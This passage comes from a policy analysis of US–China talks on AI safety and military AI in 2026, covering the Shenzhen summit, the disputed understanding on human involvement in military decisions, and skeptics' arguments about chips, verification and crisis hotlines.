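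Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned this outside its eight numbered results, in a closing paragraph that also covers the search for the remains of missing American servicemembers, and did not connect it with AI. Both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but neither presented a finished memorandum.

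Trade officials have been discussing AI, while the armed forces are working on crisis communications that may or may not cover it. If an uncrewed American vessel rammed a Chinese destroyer, it is not clear which line an officer should use. A paragraph on uncrewed systems in the memorandum could settle that.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Before the next summit, Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue than either government had published in September. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. This agenda was broader than his aim in May of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and closer to what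 the Chinese scholars had proposed.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His wording varied during the interview, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) records. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

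These are quite different commitments. A rule about any military decision would cover a missile defense system that fires automatically at an incoming missile, and perhaps a patrol vessel that steers itself, while a rule about major operations would probably cover neither. The word "involved" also leaves unclear how much control a person must have.

China's readout does not confirm the agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions, and it presents the statement as Xi's own view rather than something the presidents agreed. Xi had said nearly the same in Washington two months earlier. The Chinese text does not contradict Bessent's account, but the evidence for the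 agreement still rests on that account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue's promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Officials may have counted the summit itself. By contrast, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that China's commerce ministry announced the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

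Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Such restrictions were Beijing's main public complaint after the Geneva talks in 2024. This time, Xi still met Trump and called for more communication on AI. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

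### The agenda against the record

The table compares Hass and Kahl's three agenda items with what the governments and their officials have made public. It splits the military AI item in two. Officials may have discussed more in private.

| Agenda item | Discussed | Agreed | No public sign of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unintended military escalation | Bessent named preventing misunderstandings as an aim of the SI Dialogue | To set up the incident channel, which may or may not cover military accidents; to conclude a military crisis memorandum, not specific to AI | Rules for encounters with uncrewed craft; advance notice of deployments |
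| Human oversight and international law | Xi called for human control of AI in general, in September and November 2026 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima); human involvement in major military operations, on Bessent's word only | What counts as human control; how the law of war applies to AI-enabled weapons |
| Threats to infrastructure and public safety | Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors; he also expected exchanges on testing models | Nothing specific, though the incident channel could carry warnings of such attacks | Limits on the two governments' own attacks on infrastructure; safeguards against AI-assisted pathogens |
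| AI-made disinformation | Nothing reported | Nothing | Tracing deepfakes; labels; limits on state information operations; a channel for clarifying intentions |

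## Why do skeptics doubt such talks, and how strong are the replies?

Few critics oppose talks altogether. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, comes closest to doing so. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, he said he did not "see the path right now" and would be very wary of a dialogue, according to Semafor. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council staff, expects very little from Beijing but would accept a narrow dialogue. Others favor talks but doubt that a particular tool, such as a hotline, will work. Most of the critics are discussing AI safety in general, where the main worry is terrorists or criminals with powerful models, so their objections don't all apply equally to the military dialogue that Hass and Kahl proposed.

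### Does Beijing want safety or chips?

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations before the summit, McGuire accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping biological weapons away from terrorists. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind in AI. He put the American lead at eight months, small enough for China to believe it can catch up, and he argues that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to do so. His main evidence is the Geneva meeting, which he describes much as Singer does.

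He also notes that Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions helped bring about the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of the crisis, Washington and Moscow had signed agreements on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban.

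McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen the export controls and hope for good faith, or it could wait for an AI disaster that frightens Beijing enough. He prefers the third, which is to combine a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure". The United States would close the loopholes that let Chinese firms buy American chips, rent them through the cloud, smuggle them through other countries or make their own with American tools. He writes that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so tighter controls could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He argues that a Chinese government that far behind would fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its promises because it would expect Washington to catch any cheating with its better models.

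McGuire's expectation that a larger AI lead would make Beijing more willing to negotiate is doubtful. If Chinese strategists think arms control is how the strong protect their lead, a larger lead should make them more suspicious of it. America's much larger nuclear arsenal has not had that effect either. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, observes that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind. The AI lead may also be hard to extend. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models narrowed the gap on benchmark scores from 9 percent in May to about 3 percent in October. Benchmark scores don't convert neatly into months of lead, though, and McGuire could reply that the gap narrowed because export controls are leaky.

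Supporters of talks usually answer McGuire by proposing to keep chips off the agenda. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose talks without bargaining. Officials would exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, each government would then act on its own, and export controls would stay in a separate forum. Singer, at the Carnegie Endowment, also rejects any "chips for safety" deal. McGuire wants chips excluded too, so he and these supporters disagree mainly about what talks can achieve. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, is an exception. According to Domino Theory, he would consider trading looser controls for a safety pact, because the controls did not stop China from building powerful AI.

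Excluding chips from the talks does not settle what Beijing wants. American officials can refuse to discuss chip controls, but they cannot stop Chinese officials from raising them. If chips were all Beijing wanted, though, it would have little reason to attend. Some evidence suggests that it has other motives. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

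Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, is less encouraging, finding that the Chinese institutions working on extreme risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. When the minister of state security described six kinds of AI risk in September, he started with political security, including fake videos of leaders that might cause unrest. Beijing does seem to care about AI safety, but its idea of safety includes protecting the Party.

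In November, Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the new chip restrictions, which also counts against the simplest version of McGuire's claim. Relief from the controls can't be his only condition for talking, although he may be hoping for it later.

### Would anyone know if China cheated?

McGuire also argues that nobody could verify an agreement limiting China's AI, and that China would probably break it. Critics often cite Obama and Xi's promise in September 2015 that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage.

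Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat*, a 2018 brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Beijing sent a senior Party official to negotiate after news reports that Washington was about to impose sanctions over Chinese hacking. FireEye, a security company, found that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. By 2018 several companies were reporting new attacks, and Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was well outside the agreement. But according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*, Joyce also said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically.

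It is hard to say how much the promise achieved. The fall in hacking seems to have begun before the two presidents made it, and Segal and Laskai think a reorganization of the Chinese military's hacking units may explain the fall just as well as American diplomacy does. The hackers may also have become harder to spot. Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the later attacks. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may only have moved the work from conspicuous military hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have decided that it had little to gain from complying once the first Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. The second explanation is a problem for maximum pressure, because it suggests that more pressure helped end a promise that earlier pressure had helped produce.

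The wording was also weak, because a hack of an American defense contractor could count as forbidden commercial theft or as ordinary spying, depending on its purpose. Kimmel points out that neither government trusts the other to judge intent.

Supporters of talks reply that a warning needs much less checking than a limit on military AI. The incident channel that Elmgren and Koh propose would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. If Beijing never used it, Washington would be in roughly the same position as now. If Beijing sent a false warning, American analysts could check it against their own network or radar data. A false reassurance would be more dangerous because it might delay a response, so neither side should treat a message as proof.

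This reply gets weaker as the aims become more ambitious. Engineers can try a testing method the other side shares, and a navy can check whether foreign drones turn up where their owner said they would. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions would be about as hard to check as the Lima principle. A limit on training powerful models would require each country to have some view into the other's data centers. Kimmel mentions Plan A, a proposal under which countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029, and doubts that China would offer the transparency such deals need. According to China Daily, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now at a Brookings event in October. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

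### Is nuclear command a special case?

McGuire considers the Lima agreement sensible, but he calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one". He sees no other military capability for which the two governments would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. Some supporters of talks make points that support his view. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president conceded anything in Lima, because each already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview from May 2026, the Brookings scholar Kyle Chan tells Hass that neither side is likely to accept binding limits on its military AI for now. Lee finds little in the Chinese military's public doctrine to suggest that anyone there wants restraint.

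Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave a better than even chance of progress to only two, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The survey proves little, since it covered only thirteen people, many of them Kimmel's own contacts. Still, the difference gives some reason to doubt that governments will follow the experts' lead, as Hass and Kahl expect.

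The Shenzhen understanding is so far compatible with McGuire's view, even though by Bessent's account it covers more than nuclear weapons. Neither government has defined the terms "involved" and "major". If a general orders an offensive and software then picks a thousand targets, a human was "involved" in launching a "major" operation, but neither army has given up anything. Bessent himself said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). McGuire would be wrong if both armies accepted a rule that an officer must properly review every target, because that rule would slow them down.

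McGuire's objection matters less for measures that leave the AI in place, such as marking drones or announcing patrols. Stokes and Remler of CNAS call military AI "the most tractable issue" for the two governments, since both want to avoid unintended escalation. They would have the armed forces first discuss cases such as an AI system launching a cyberattack against the wrong target, then move toward shared norms. Chan also thinks Xi may want official talks on military AI to prevent miscalculation, even while refusing limits. McGuire's point is therefore a good reason to expect little progress on human oversight of conventional weapons, but it does not rule out progress on avoiding accidents.

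### Will anyone pick up the phone?

The skeptics' best evidence is China's record of delaying or ignoring American messages during crises. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, cite a case from 1999, when President Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. In 2016, in a case similar to the hypothetical drone collision in the South China Sea, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged the radio messages asking for its return, and then ignored them.

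Beijing continued to cancel or refuse talks during disputes with Washington. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, it canceled talks between theater commanders, defense policy talks and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022). On 4 February 2023 the Pentagon shot down a Chinese balloon and immediately requested a call between the two defense chiefs. Ratner (2023), a Pentagon official, told the Senate that China had declined. A Chinese military spokesman said the Americans had failed to create "a proper atmosphere" for dialogue (The Washington Times, 2023). In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, Beijing put off a new round of arms-control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the responsibility "fully lies with the US"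 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024).

Freeman and McFarland explain why Beijing behaves this way. Chinese leaders think a hotline encourages American forces to take more risks near China, like a seatbelt for a speeding driver. Chinese strategists also see crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage. Officials below the top leadership cannot safely talk to foreigners until the leaders have decided on a response, which may take days.

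The defense telephone link did work in the fall of 2020, when General Mark Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump would not start a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Beijing welcomed the call because it feared imminent American military action, a fear it did not have during the balloon incident. If they are right, an AI channel would have its best chance of working when Beijing was frightened, as after a cyberattack of unknown origin, and a poor chance after an American drone had injured Chinese sailors.

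Some of the obstacles are procedural. Elmgren and Koh note that a call on the defense link requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too long for an emergency. Freeman and McFarland like the idea of a text-based line on which a junior officer could acknowledge a message without formally replying. But better equipment won't help when Beijing has decided not to talk, so they also recommend regular, low-profile meetings. Washington and Beijing held such talks from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, although some were reportedly little more than shouting matches. Elmgren and Koh would place the AI channel in civilian agencies and use it for routine exchanges between emergencies.

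Regular meetings also have a mixed record. Godek and Elmgren model their standing dialogue on the maritime agreement, whose meetings Beijing canceled in 2022 over Pelosi's visit. China also suspended civilian climate talks over the visit. The two militaries later resumed their meetings, so the arrangement has recovered from a crisis but has not kept working during one. Elmgren and Koh's channel would also exclude clearly hostile incidents that one side attributes to the other government. After a collision at sea, the two sides would disagree about whether it was hostile, and they might end up using the defense link again. Unofficial talks may hold up better. Freeman and McFarland partly credit them for the success in 2020, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has outlasted every suspension since it began.

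### Who would gain from talking?

Blumenthal fears that a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. But Andy Kim, a fellow Democrat, told Semafor that he was open to talks, and the Republican James Lankford supported them. Singer would address the risk of theft by limiting what each side shares. Americans could explain how they organize safety tests, but would not share specialized biological knowledge or the prompts they use to make models disclose sensitive data. AI companies would help officials decide what can be shared.

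American officials would also learn from the talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, who says talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going". According to McGuire, China already gets American technology by smuggling chips and copying models, so a few carefully prepared meetings would probably add little to what it gets. Some risk remains because knowing how to test a model for dangerous abilities overlaps with knowing how to bring those abilities out.

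Some critics say that diplomacy encourages accommodation. Stokes and Remler reply that it is also a way to deliver firm messages and strengthen deterrence, which seems right. Other skeptics say an agreement would constrain Washington more than Beijing. Stokes and Remler admit that China's record on the 2015 cyber deal is poor, but note that the United States already has a policy on military AI and that 54 other countries support its principles. American diplomats could therefore promote rules that their own forces already follow.

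This answers only part of the objection, because Congress and the press can expose an American violation much more easily than anyone can expose a Chinese one. A promise that is hard to verify would therefore still constrain Washington more than Beijing, though this imbalance hardly matters for a hotline.

### Suspicion in Beijing

Many people in China suspect that American talk of safety is another means of containment. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he said this would require cooperation with China. He also warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead, and wanted to keep restricting its access to chips. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026)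 reports that the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering". Amodei does not speak for Washington, and the Global Times has its own propaganda purposes. But the suspicion is understandable when Amodei asks in the same essay for China's cooperation and for measures to keep China behind.

Chinese scholars make the point more carefully. Xiao Qian, responding to Sisson, argues that confidence-building on AI requires the two countries to get beyond the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, thinks China, as the weaker military power, cannot be as open as the United States in building crisis channels. A commentary on China-US Focus warns that without trust and effective channels,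 both countries fear falling behind and spend more on arms.

McGuire's plan would make this suspicion worse. The United States would invite China to talk about safety while widening its own lead until Beijing had "little leverage", and Chinese officials can read the plan because he published it. Chu's case for talks has the same flaw, since she also mentioned learning how to exploit China's vulnerabilities, which may reassure US senators but could easily alarm Chinese negotiators.

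MacCarthy and Schonander are more careful about this, saying that Washington should not use safety talks to limit China's AI capabilities. They also advise against pressing China to restrict open-source models, because Beijing would see that as a backdoor attempt to hold back its companies. Following this advice would remove one source of suspicion but leave the export controls in place. In July 2024 Lin accused Washington of trying to "block and suppress" China's chip industry. Chan expects Xi to seek some limit on how far such measures will go, which a dialogue that excludes export controls cannot offer.
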